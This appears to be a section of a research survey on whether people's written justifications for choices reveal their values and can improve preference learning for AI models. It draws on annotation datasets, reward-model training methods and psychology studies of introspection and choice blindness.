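HelpSteer3-Preference, released by NVIDIA, contains 40,476 pairs of answers. More than 6,400 paid raters from 77 countries and regions compared them, with three to five raters for each pair. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and work experience to judge code. Each rater chose a point on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and justified the choice in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words).

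Raters had to begin these sentences with a set phrase such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". They had to avoid the first person, vague statements and lists, and they couldn't use AI tools. They also had to apply criteria in a fixed order, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity. If two answers seemed tied, they had to rate the shorter one slightly better.

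These rules make the justifications weak evidence of a rater's own values. A rater who loves long, chatty answers would have to set that taste aside and could not write "I like". Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points, because the task might be too subjective. This filtering is sensible for a general measure of quality, but it removes some of the disagreements that would show how people's values differ.

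The instructions also affect which reasons raters give. Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4%, about clarity in 49.5%, and about length or detail in 31.2%. In the coding tasks, words about length or detail appeared in 38.0%, probably because the guidelines there told raters to check for enough comments in the code. An earlier dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference, had correctness words in 67.7% of its justifications, but those justifications were more than twice as long, so its raters didn't necessarily care more about correctness.

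Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, suits the study of individuals better (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Its 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. They chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation, and wrote some of the opening prompts and all of the later ones. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One annotator preferred an answer "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace".

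That explanation suggests a value, patience with children, that a list of quality criteria would miss. The annotators were still doing a paid job, with training, attention tests and human checks of their explanations. But the median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, or about 29 explanations if everyone explained the same share of their comparisons. By comparison, the Dutch energy survey collected an average of nearly four justifications from each person who wrote any.

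Zhang and colleagues also changed which answers people could choose from. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four answers are secular, no choice can show that they wanted a religious one. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only about 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values such as religion and family ties. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

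A written explanation could help with the same problem, because a person can write "none of these mentions prayer" when every option leaves it out. In PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations with AI models, people mostly gave such comments after a whole conversation, so the comments are harder to link to one choice.

### Reasons as an extra training target

The most direct way to use a reason is to make the model predict it. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) does this by extending DPO. It starts from the probability that a rater makes a certain choice and also gives a certain reason, *r*:

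*P*(choice and *r*) = *P*(choice) × *P*(*r* given the choice)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum. The paper adds a weight, *γ*, for the reason:

loss = −log *P*(choice) − *γ* × log *P*(*r* given the choice)

The weight *γ* matters because the exact wording of any reason is improbable. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to the rater's choice and 1% to the exact words of the reason, though the second figure would usually be lower. Before weighting, the choice adds 0.22 to the loss and the reason adds 4.6. With *γ* at 1, the model would mostly learn to imitate the reasons, while at 0.05 the two parts would be about equal.

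Training a model to write reasons such as "because it is more accurate" is meant to make it favour accuracy too. The paper reports that training with reasons needed fewer comparisons and made the models less wordy. However, the formula doesn't force a model's preferences to match the reasons it writes. A model could learn that raters usually mention accuracy and still favour long answers.

A language model wrote the reasons in those experiments. Human justifications could replace them, but their form would matter. In HelpSteer3-Preference, justifications must open with about eight words that only repeat the choice, which leaves about 12 words for the reason in a 20-word justification.

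A later method has the reward model write a reason before it scores an answer. Wang and colleagues trained such models to write a critique and then predict the raters' scores. The training penalises a model for the distance between its scores and the raters' scores, and for breaking the output format. It never compares the critique with what the raters wrote. So although the dataset contains human justifications, the models learned only from the scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two tests of whether a reward model recognises the better answer:

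| Training comparisons | RM-Bench, score only | RM-Bench, critique first | JudgeBench, score only | JudgeBench, critique first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Other languages | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| All | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

Reward models that wrote a critique before scoring were more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.2 points, and almost equally accurate in the sixth. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the best results to 85.5% and 78.6%. But some of the gain may come from the starting model, because the models that wrote critiques started from a language model already trained to reason, while the others started from a different one. An attempt to train critique-writing models from the same starting model as the others failed. Each critique also takes more than 100 times as much computation as a plain score.

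Both tests mainly measure whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, including in mathematics and code, so better scores don't show that the critiques helped the model understand anyone's values.

### Profiles written in plain language

A model can also receive a description of a person's values along with the prompt. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) calls this description a *value profile*. One language model writes the profile from a person's earlier ratings, and another uses it to predict how that person would rate something new. For the solar street, a profile might read, "Distrusts large companies and will pay more to be independent of them."

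The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings and predicted people's ratings better than demographic details did. The original ratings predicted them better still, as expected, since a summary of someone's ratings can't contain more information about them than the ratings do. The advantage of a profile is that its subject can read it and object to it. A profile that also drew on the person's justifications could contain information that the ratings lack, but it would depend on how honestly and completely they explained themselves.

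Giving a model a person's past choices without any description can work badly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated users who each always preferred answers that expressed one value. They put ten earlier prompts and the chosen answers into a model's instructions, then measured how often its new answers expressed the value more strongly than its usual answers. If the examples had no effect, the rate would be 50%. For traditional values, the rate was 49% to 52% when the choices came from ordinary sets of answers and 53% to 59% when the sets were deliberately diverse. For *survival values*, which stress economic and physical security, even diverse sets gave only 43% and 53% with the two models tested.

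Retraining the models worked much better. With DPO and diverse sets, the rate for traditional values was about 81%, compared with 49% to 56% with ordinary sets. This improvement came from better options, without any explanations. A developer who can make only one change might learn more by varying the answers than by adding a comment box.

A written profile such as "values religion and family tradition" might have helped where the ten choices did not, because the models would not have had to infer the preference. The models could write traditional answers when prompted for variety. But Zhang and colleagues did not test written profiles, and their simulated users each had one simple preference, which made them far easier to describe than real people.

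### Learned weights that people can correct

*From Weights to Words*, by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, combines generated reasons with corrections from the people whose preferences the system is learning. It starts from the observation that people dismiss most of the differences between two options without noticing. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we may suspect that small classes mattered, but not that alphabetical order did. A statistical model can't rule out irrelevant differences like this unless someone supplies the common sense to do so.

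The method gets it from a language model in five steps:

1. A program picks 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. The language model writes five reasons for choosing each option, which makes about 1,000 reasons.
3. It groups these into themes and condenses them into a short list of *dimensions*, such as "privacy" or "financial prudence".
4. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
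5. A regression finds which combination of the 4,096 numbers that represent an option best matches the scores for each dimension.

The system can then describe a person with ten weights, one for each dimension. After each choice, it shows the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, with statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group of participants could confirm or remove each statement, and another could set it to one of five levels, from "downplay" to "prioritize".

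The system averages these responses to get a feedback value for each dimension. Suppose the levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the system suggests three times that a resident prioritises cost. If she confirms this once and removes it twice, the feedback value is (2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. Removing a statement counts as 0, so she can't tell the system that the opposite is true. In the version with five levels, she could choose "downplay" every time and lower the value to −2.

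The system rescales the feedback values to the size of the weights it learned from choices. It then looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

misfit to the choices + (*λ*/2) × Σ*θ*ₖ² + (*μ*/2) × Σ(*θ*ₖ − feedbackₖ)²

The middle term discourages extreme weights. The last one pulls each weight towards what the person said, and *μ* sets how hard it pulls.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method online with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices.

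A third of the participants gave no feedback, so their choices tested the dimensions alone. The ten generated dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak comparison because they discard most of the information about the options. A standard statistical method that finds the ten directions along which the options vary most, without naming them, did about as well as the generated dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. So the generated reasons clearly improved prediction only for dilemmas, though they made the weights readable in both tasks.

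The next table shows how much people's feedback added to the generated dimensions. The researchers calculated the gain twice, first with settings tuned on other participants and then with the settings the system used during the test. A star marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Task and kind of feedback | Gain with tuned settings (points) | Gain with original settings (points) | Preference for the summary that used feedback |
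|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 |

With 20 choices per person, the largest gain was about one more correct prediction. With the original settings, three of the four gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Those settings gave people's feedback too much influence, and for dilemmas the tuned system nearly always gave it much less. Feedback also helped most when people had made only a few choices. That is encouraging for a council with one short survey, though it would need a pilot study to find suitable settings.

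The last column comes from a different test. Participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that didn't, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour the first. All four groups preferred the summary that used their feedback. The preference was strongest for films, where the summaries people saw came from settings that had barely improved the predictions. People may like a summary because it repeats what they have just told the system. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right, even if it matters for whether they feel the system has treated them fairly.

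The researchers suggest that the gains were small because real people may consistently overstate some of their preferences and understate others. On dilemmas, the version with five levels gained 5.7 points with simulated people who reported their true preferences but made a mistake about one time in ten. With real people and the same settings, it gained 1.1 points.

The list of dimensions may also be at fault. For moral dilemmas, it included moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and creativity, but not care or fairness, two of the main moral foundations. A participant who chose out of compassion could remove the wrong statements but not add the right one. The researchers did not check their dimensions against an established list of values.

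The method looks least promising for answers from AI assistants. Fifteen dimensions, mostly about style, covered 6% of the variation between those answers, while ten dimensions covered about 15% for dilemmas and films. The researchers did not test the version for AI answers with people.

### Reasons from people and reasons from models

Much of the evidence for training with reasons comes from reasons that a language model generated. These reasons can make the trained model more accurate, but they don't give the same information about a person as that person's own words.

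In the solar example, a household's own mention of sustainability raised the chance that the household put sustainability first from 50% to 78%. Suppose instead that a language model sees only the purchase and writes the reason itself. It can't distinguish households that put sustainability first from those that put cost first, so if it writes "to reduce emissions" for 70% of households, it does so for 70% of each group. The chance then stays at 50%, however convincing the reason sounds.

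A generated reason can still help because it contains general knowledge about what people care about. For example, the ten dimensions in *From Weights to Words* steer the system away from explanations such as alphabetical order. They act as normative assumptions, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. They may suit most people but lead to wrong inferences about someone with unusual priorities, whose reasons the language model didn't generate.

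If the language model has also read a person's earlier choices or messages, the reason it gives can summarise what those reveal about the person, as a value profile does. The summary may be very useful to a system that would otherwise miss the pattern, but the evidence still comes from what the person chose or wrote.

A reason that the system generates and the person checks provides evidence somewhere between a choice alone and a reason the person writes. Rejecting "You prioritize efficiency" gives the system information that the choice alone did not. Confirming it is probably weaker evidence, because people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have written. They also see only the reasons the system offers.

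Human justifications can reveal more, but how much depends on the instructions raters receive. A rater for HelpSteer3-Preference who writes that an answer is "more accurate" may only be applying the guidelines, while an annotator for Community Alignment who praises an answer for being patient with children has chosen that standard more freely. Neither paper tests whether adding people's own explanations improves a model. Wang and colleagues trained on scores for HelpSteer3-Preference, and Zhang and colleagues trained on simulated preferences for Community Alignment.

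Community Alignment has enough data per person to test whether explanations help. Researchers could take people with at least 26 conversations and estimate each person's preferences from the first 20, using choices alone, choices with the person's own explanations, or choices with generated explanations. They could then compare how well each version predicts the remaining choices. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could also swap explanations between people who picked the same answer. If this made the predictions worse, the explanations would contain information about the individual that the choice did not; otherwise, they would be helping by showing what people in general care about.

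## Are the reasons people give the reasons that moved them?

The householder who was "tired of the energy company deciding what we pay" seems to put self-determination first. A system can label her answer correctly, rank her values to match, and still be wrong about her, because her own account may be mistaken. Four different things could be wrong with it:

- Wanting independence may not have caused the purchase. She may have bought panels because both neighbours had just done so.
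- She may not endorse the reason. After thinking about it for longer, she might decide that independence is a poor reason to spend so much money.
- The reason may not predict what she does next, such as whether she joins an energy cooperative that costs slightly more than her old supplier.
- The question may have produced the reason. She may never have thought about independence until someone wanted an explanation.

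The reason a person gives for a choice can be wrong about what caused it, what she values or what she will do, and still be right about the other two. Suppose a woman says she bought something to be more independent, when in fact she copied her neighbours. If she also cares a great deal about independence, her answer is wrong about the purchase but right about her values. Psychologists have mostly tested whether people know the causes of their choices, but a council planning next year's energy policy mostly needs to know what residents endorse and what they will do.

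### Did the reason cause the choice?

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) makes the best-known case that people often can't say what caused their choices. In one of their studies, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

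In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The pair "ocean" and "moon" was expected to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight tests of this kind, students who had learned the relevant pair were twice as likely to give the expected answer (20% against 10%). Almost all of them remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

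People also reported influences that weren't there. Students read a sad extract from a novel, some with a passage about a baby's messy crib and others without it. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the extract more moving.

In a fourth study, the most worrying for anyone who reads justifications, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent more, although it was the same in both. They insisted that disliking him hadn't affected how they judged his accent, and that the accent had made them like him less. Similarly, a resident who distrusts the company behind a wind farm may come to find turbines ugly, and then give the view as the reason for voting no.

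Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they largely share with others in their culture. Their main evidence comes from people who only read a description of an experiment, and whose guesses about what would influence the participants were very similar to what the participants reported. On this account, people are often right about their reasons because the plausible cause is often the real one, but a well-informed stranger would be right just as often. The householder's answer would then be no better than a reason that a language model generates from the purchase alone.

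The studies support a weaker conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the hidden influence was often only one cause among several. In the detergent study, for example, if 10 students in 100 give the expected answer without the cue and 20 give it with the cue, about half of those 20 would have given it anyway, and a reason like "My mother uses Tide" may fully explain their answer.

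These results also matter less for values than they first appear to, because people can miss an influence on their choice and still correctly report the standard they were applying. The shoppers had to pick the best-quality stockings, and they could be right that they were judging quality even if they didn't realise that a pair's position made it seem better. Someone estimating value preferences needs to know the standard, but not everything that made an option seem to meet it. This argument fails when the hidden influence replaces the standard altogether, as it does if the householder was only copying her neighbours.

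In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how they trade one consideration against another, which is much closer to a value preference. In their main studies, each person made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices and calculated how closely the two sets matched for each person.

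On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. These figures are slightly inflated, because about half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute and could score 1 just by naming it. Without such participants, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues then paid other people to work out the same weights from a complete record of someone's choices. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. So people apparently knew something about their own weights that their choices didn't show, which contradicts the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson. The researchers also asked decision scientists to predict the results, and the scientists underestimated how accurate people would be about their own weights.

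Earlier studies had found less self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues think this is partly because those studies assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes and adds the results. In their own data, only 40% of people chose that way, and the rest took shortcuts. A researcher who fits the wrong rule to someone's choices will get the wrong weights, and will then think the person is mistaken for reporting different ones.

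In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) reports that 471 people had only limited awareness of how they chose. But each person made just 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, so the weights inferred from their behaviour may be less reliable than the ones they reported.

The two lines of research seem compatible. People can know fairly well how they weigh cost against size when they are looking at both, and still not notice that they favour whatever is on the right. However, the conditions in Morris and colleagues' studies were very favourable to accurate self-reports. People had just made 100 similar choices, and the researchers gave them a list of everything that might have mattered. A resident who fills in a comment box has made one decision and has no list. The studies also used attributes that are easy to admit to caring about, such as kitchens. People may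 be less frank about caring about the sale price of their house.

### Did the question shape the reason?

Surveys usually ask for a reason after the choice, so people may work out their reason from the choice in front of them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people can do this without noticing. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of each person's 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

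People noticed at once in only 13% of 354 such trials. Counting every later suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%. People didn't notice more often when the two faces looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some people then explained their choice by praising a feature that only the wrong face had, which can't have been their real reason. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so their original choice still influenced what they said. Many answers were so general that they could have described either face.

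Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices. The raters found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty. A council therefore shouldn't assume that a justification is genuine because it is confident and specific.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found the same effect for moral opinions, a less trivial subject than faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that the government should not monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A strip of paper on the first page then came away without anyone noticing, revealing two of the statements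 with their meanings reversed. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

The experimenters reversed two of each person's answers, then asked people to read some of their answers aloud, including the reversed ones, and explain them. Of these people, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Raters who saw only transcripts of these arguments could roughly estimate the level of agreement shown on the reversed answers. The correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for unchanged answers.

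People with stronger opinions on an issue noticed the reversals more often, but even among the most extreme ratings, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at noticing them than anyone else.

One explanation is that these people had no real opinion. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this explanation, because the issues were prominent in Swedish public debate and people's ratings were far from neutral. Another possibility is that many people hold the values on both sides. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for or against surveillance, depending on which position they think they took. If so, a person's justification is decent evidence that they hold the value they mention, but poor evidence that they rank it above the other.

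The experiments with swapped answers show that people can produce a convincing reason from a recorded choice alone. They don't show that people invent reasons for choices they really made, and ordinary surveys don't swap answers. A reason produced only from the recorded choice adds no information beyond that choice, so a system that combines the two would count the same evidence twice. In the Dutch energy survey, residents' points and justifications often conflicted, which suggests that residents weren't merely explaining their points, although the value-option matrix probably caused many of those conflicts.

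Explaining a choice, or just being stuck with one, may also change what a person wants. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people who didn't notice their chosen option had been swapped for the one they rejected liked the rejected option more afterwards. A householder who has just written that she wanted independence may want it slightly more than she did before. Her answer would then be true when the council reads it, even if it wasn't true when she bought the panels.

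A council can measure part of this effect by asking a random half of its residents for their reasons before they choose and the other half afterwards. If self-determination comes up twice as often in one half, the order of the questions is influencing the answers. The comparison won't show which order gives truer answers. It also may not detect that people adapt their wording to whoever will read it, because both halves may do so equally.

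### Does the person endorse the reason?

On Samuel Scheffler's view of valuing, a reason a resident would stand by after reflection is evidence of what they value, even if the reason didn't cause their choice.

Jonathan Haidt's work on *moral dumbfounding* also casts doubt on whether the reasons people give are the ones that moved them. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, tell nobody and suffer no harm. Most students said this was wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many dropped their reasons but kept their verdict, and said they couldn't explain it. Haidt concludes that the verdict comes from an intuition and that people look for reasons afterwards.

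If he is right, a reason can fail a simple test of endorsement. If someone gives up the reason and nothing else changes, including their view, then the view didn't depend on it. Suppose a resident says they object to wind turbines because the turbines kill birds. An official shows that these turbines will kill hardly any, and the resident still objects. It is natural to conclude that the objection was never about birds.

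But the resident may not believe the official. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) raised this objection to the dumbfounding study in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. When they asked people about the brother and sister, many didn't accept that the two would come to no harm. Harm was still a good reason for these people, and the interviewer had only told them to ignore it. Once the researchers took such beliefs into account, very few people seemed to be dumbfounded. Before deciding that a reason is an excuse, the council should ask whether the resident accepts the evidence against it.

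Choice blindness creates a different difficulty for Haidt. Hall and colleagues say their results support the idea that people construct moral reasons after the event. But they also point out that if a gut feeling had produced the original opinion, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Most of the time, it didn't seem to feel wrong to people. The results suggest that arguments play a larger part in moral opinions than theories based on intuition imply, even when people make up the arguments on the spot.

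In *Rationalization Is Rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) accepts that people often act first and then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible. But he argues that this can be useful, because instincts, habits and social norms contain information that conscious reasoning lacks. Inventing a reason for an action can turn some of that information into a belief or a goal that the person can use later.

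Suppose a family chooses a local installer for their panels out of habit, because they have always hired local firms. When someone asks why, they say that local firms come quickly when something breaks. That thought played no part in the decision, but it may explain why the habit has served them well. It is also a standard that they now endorse and will probably use, perhaps when they next hire a firm for a different kind of job.

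Cushman's argument explains why rationalising might be worth doing, but it doesn't measure how often invented reasons are good ones. It also depends on where the behaviour came from. A habit that has survived for years may well contain some wisdom, but a shopper can't learn anything useful from a preference for the stockings on the right, so a reason invented to explain that preference would be a poor guide to the next purchase.

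A council can check endorsement fairly easily by showing people what it has inferred and asking whether they agree. Hall and colleagues' results are a reason not to ask only once or with a leading question. Their experimenters summed up each reversed opinion with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", and most people went along with it. A blind comparison between two rankings avoids leading people, and the council can repeat it a week later so that it doesn't rely on a single answer.

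### Does the reason predict later choices?

The most detailed recent evidence on prediction comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI assistants that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to say how important it was to them that an AI model's answers be, for example, factual, safe, creative and in line with their values. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

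Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper, used 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people to test whether stated priorities match what people reward. They first converted each person's sliders to relative priorities, much as Schwartz recommends for questionnaires. Then they chose a measurable feature of the text to represent each of seven qualities. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. Their model lets the weight that a person gives to a feature depend on their priority for the matching quality:

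weight = average weight + *γ* × stated priority

If people give higher scores to answers with the qualities they say they want, *γ* should be positive. Its average over the seven qualities was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Scores rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of answer length, although there was no slider for length.

Chen and colleagues also measured each quality by other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each model had been, and *γ* rose to 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who gave a high priority to factual answers tended to give higher ratings to models that others had found factual, which suggests that people do have some idea of what they want. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing a priority for one quality with opinions about another, the average fell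 to −0.06.

So the first result may reflect the text features more than the people. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer, though they did find longer answers more factual. The second measure also has weaknesses, since it describes whole models rather than single answers, it uses only opinions about answers that people had chosen, and models that scored well on one quality generally scored well on the others.

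If a value-option matrix links a policy to the wrong value for a particular resident, that resident's choices can also seem to contradict their stated values.

#### Ratings of reasons, and comments in people's own words

PRISM contains two further kinds of self-report, and neither is quite a justification. After each conversation, people rated how important each quality had been in choosing their favourite answer. Chen and colleagues call these ratings "reasons", but people gave them on a slider, for qualities the researchers had chosen in advance. The ratings of importance were closely related to how well people thought the answer had done on the same quality (0.55 on a standardised scale) and barely related to the matching text feature (0.03 before adjusting for those opinions, and 0.01 after). The close match can't show that the quality caused the choice, and it may come partly from the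 form itself, because people gave both sets of ratings on the same occasion and the wording was similar.

People also wrote open feedback about each conversation, typically about 25 words, which Chen and colleagues searched for requests about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. They estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation would give length about 3.5 points less weight than someone who had never mentioned length. That would reduce the average weight of 5.56 to about 2. Relative priorities from the sliders added no detectable information about length.

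This is encouraging for free text, because a few words that people chose themselves predicted something that seven sliders did not. But "too long" names the feature the researchers were trying to predict. To predict anything from a comment such as "it should respect that this is my decision", someone would first have to work out which value it expresses and which answers serve that value.

The method for finding requests was also crude. It used fixed rules about words and phrases, and a human coder's check suggested that the rules found only about one in five requests. Roughly a quarter of what they flagged was not a request. A language model could probably read the comments better, and the link with later ratings might then be stronger or weaker.

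Oddly, requests in a conversation had no detectable connection with the weight on length in that conversation, even though people wrote them after rating the answers. If a request described what had just influenced the person's rating, the connection should have been strongest within a single conversation. Perhaps the comments reflect a lasting taste more than they explain a particular rating. The rules may also have missed too many requests for the researchers to detect a connection.

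#### How much personal information helps

A real link between words and later ratings can still be too weak to be useful. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation that the model had not seen. A model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how much each addition changed that figure:

| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
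|---|---|---|
| Added slider priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Added slider priorities, linked to opinions of each model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Added ratings of reasons from other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Added written requests and similar comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Added the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
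| Added demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Used a better model that still treats everyone alike | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points means about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. The better shared model gained one more in every 90. Written comments were the only personal information with an interval entirely above zero, and that result may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't correct the intervals for making 12 comparisons.

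The small gains don't show that everyone wants the same thing. Chen and colleagues estimate that people differ considerably in how much they reward length: the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. But six conversations per person are too few to estimate each individual's weights reliably. When the researchers split each person's conversations in two and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlations were nearly as low when they simulated people with stable differences of the size they had estimated. Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each person, which helps to explain why they could check people's reports much more precisely.

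Collecting more data from the same people has so far done little to improve models of their preferences. Kirk and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later for *PRISM-X*. According to Chen and colleagues, training a model on one person's preferences in that study was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. They also cite a study of creative writing in which 60 readers each chose between the texts in 100 pairs, and what the readers said they liked was of limited use for modelling their choices.

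Chen and colleagues didn't use written justifications for particular choices in any of their predictions. The closest things they used were ratings of reasons, which didn't improve the predictions, and open feedback, which may have improved them slightly. The written explanations in Community Alignment would allow a fairer test of whether written justifications help.
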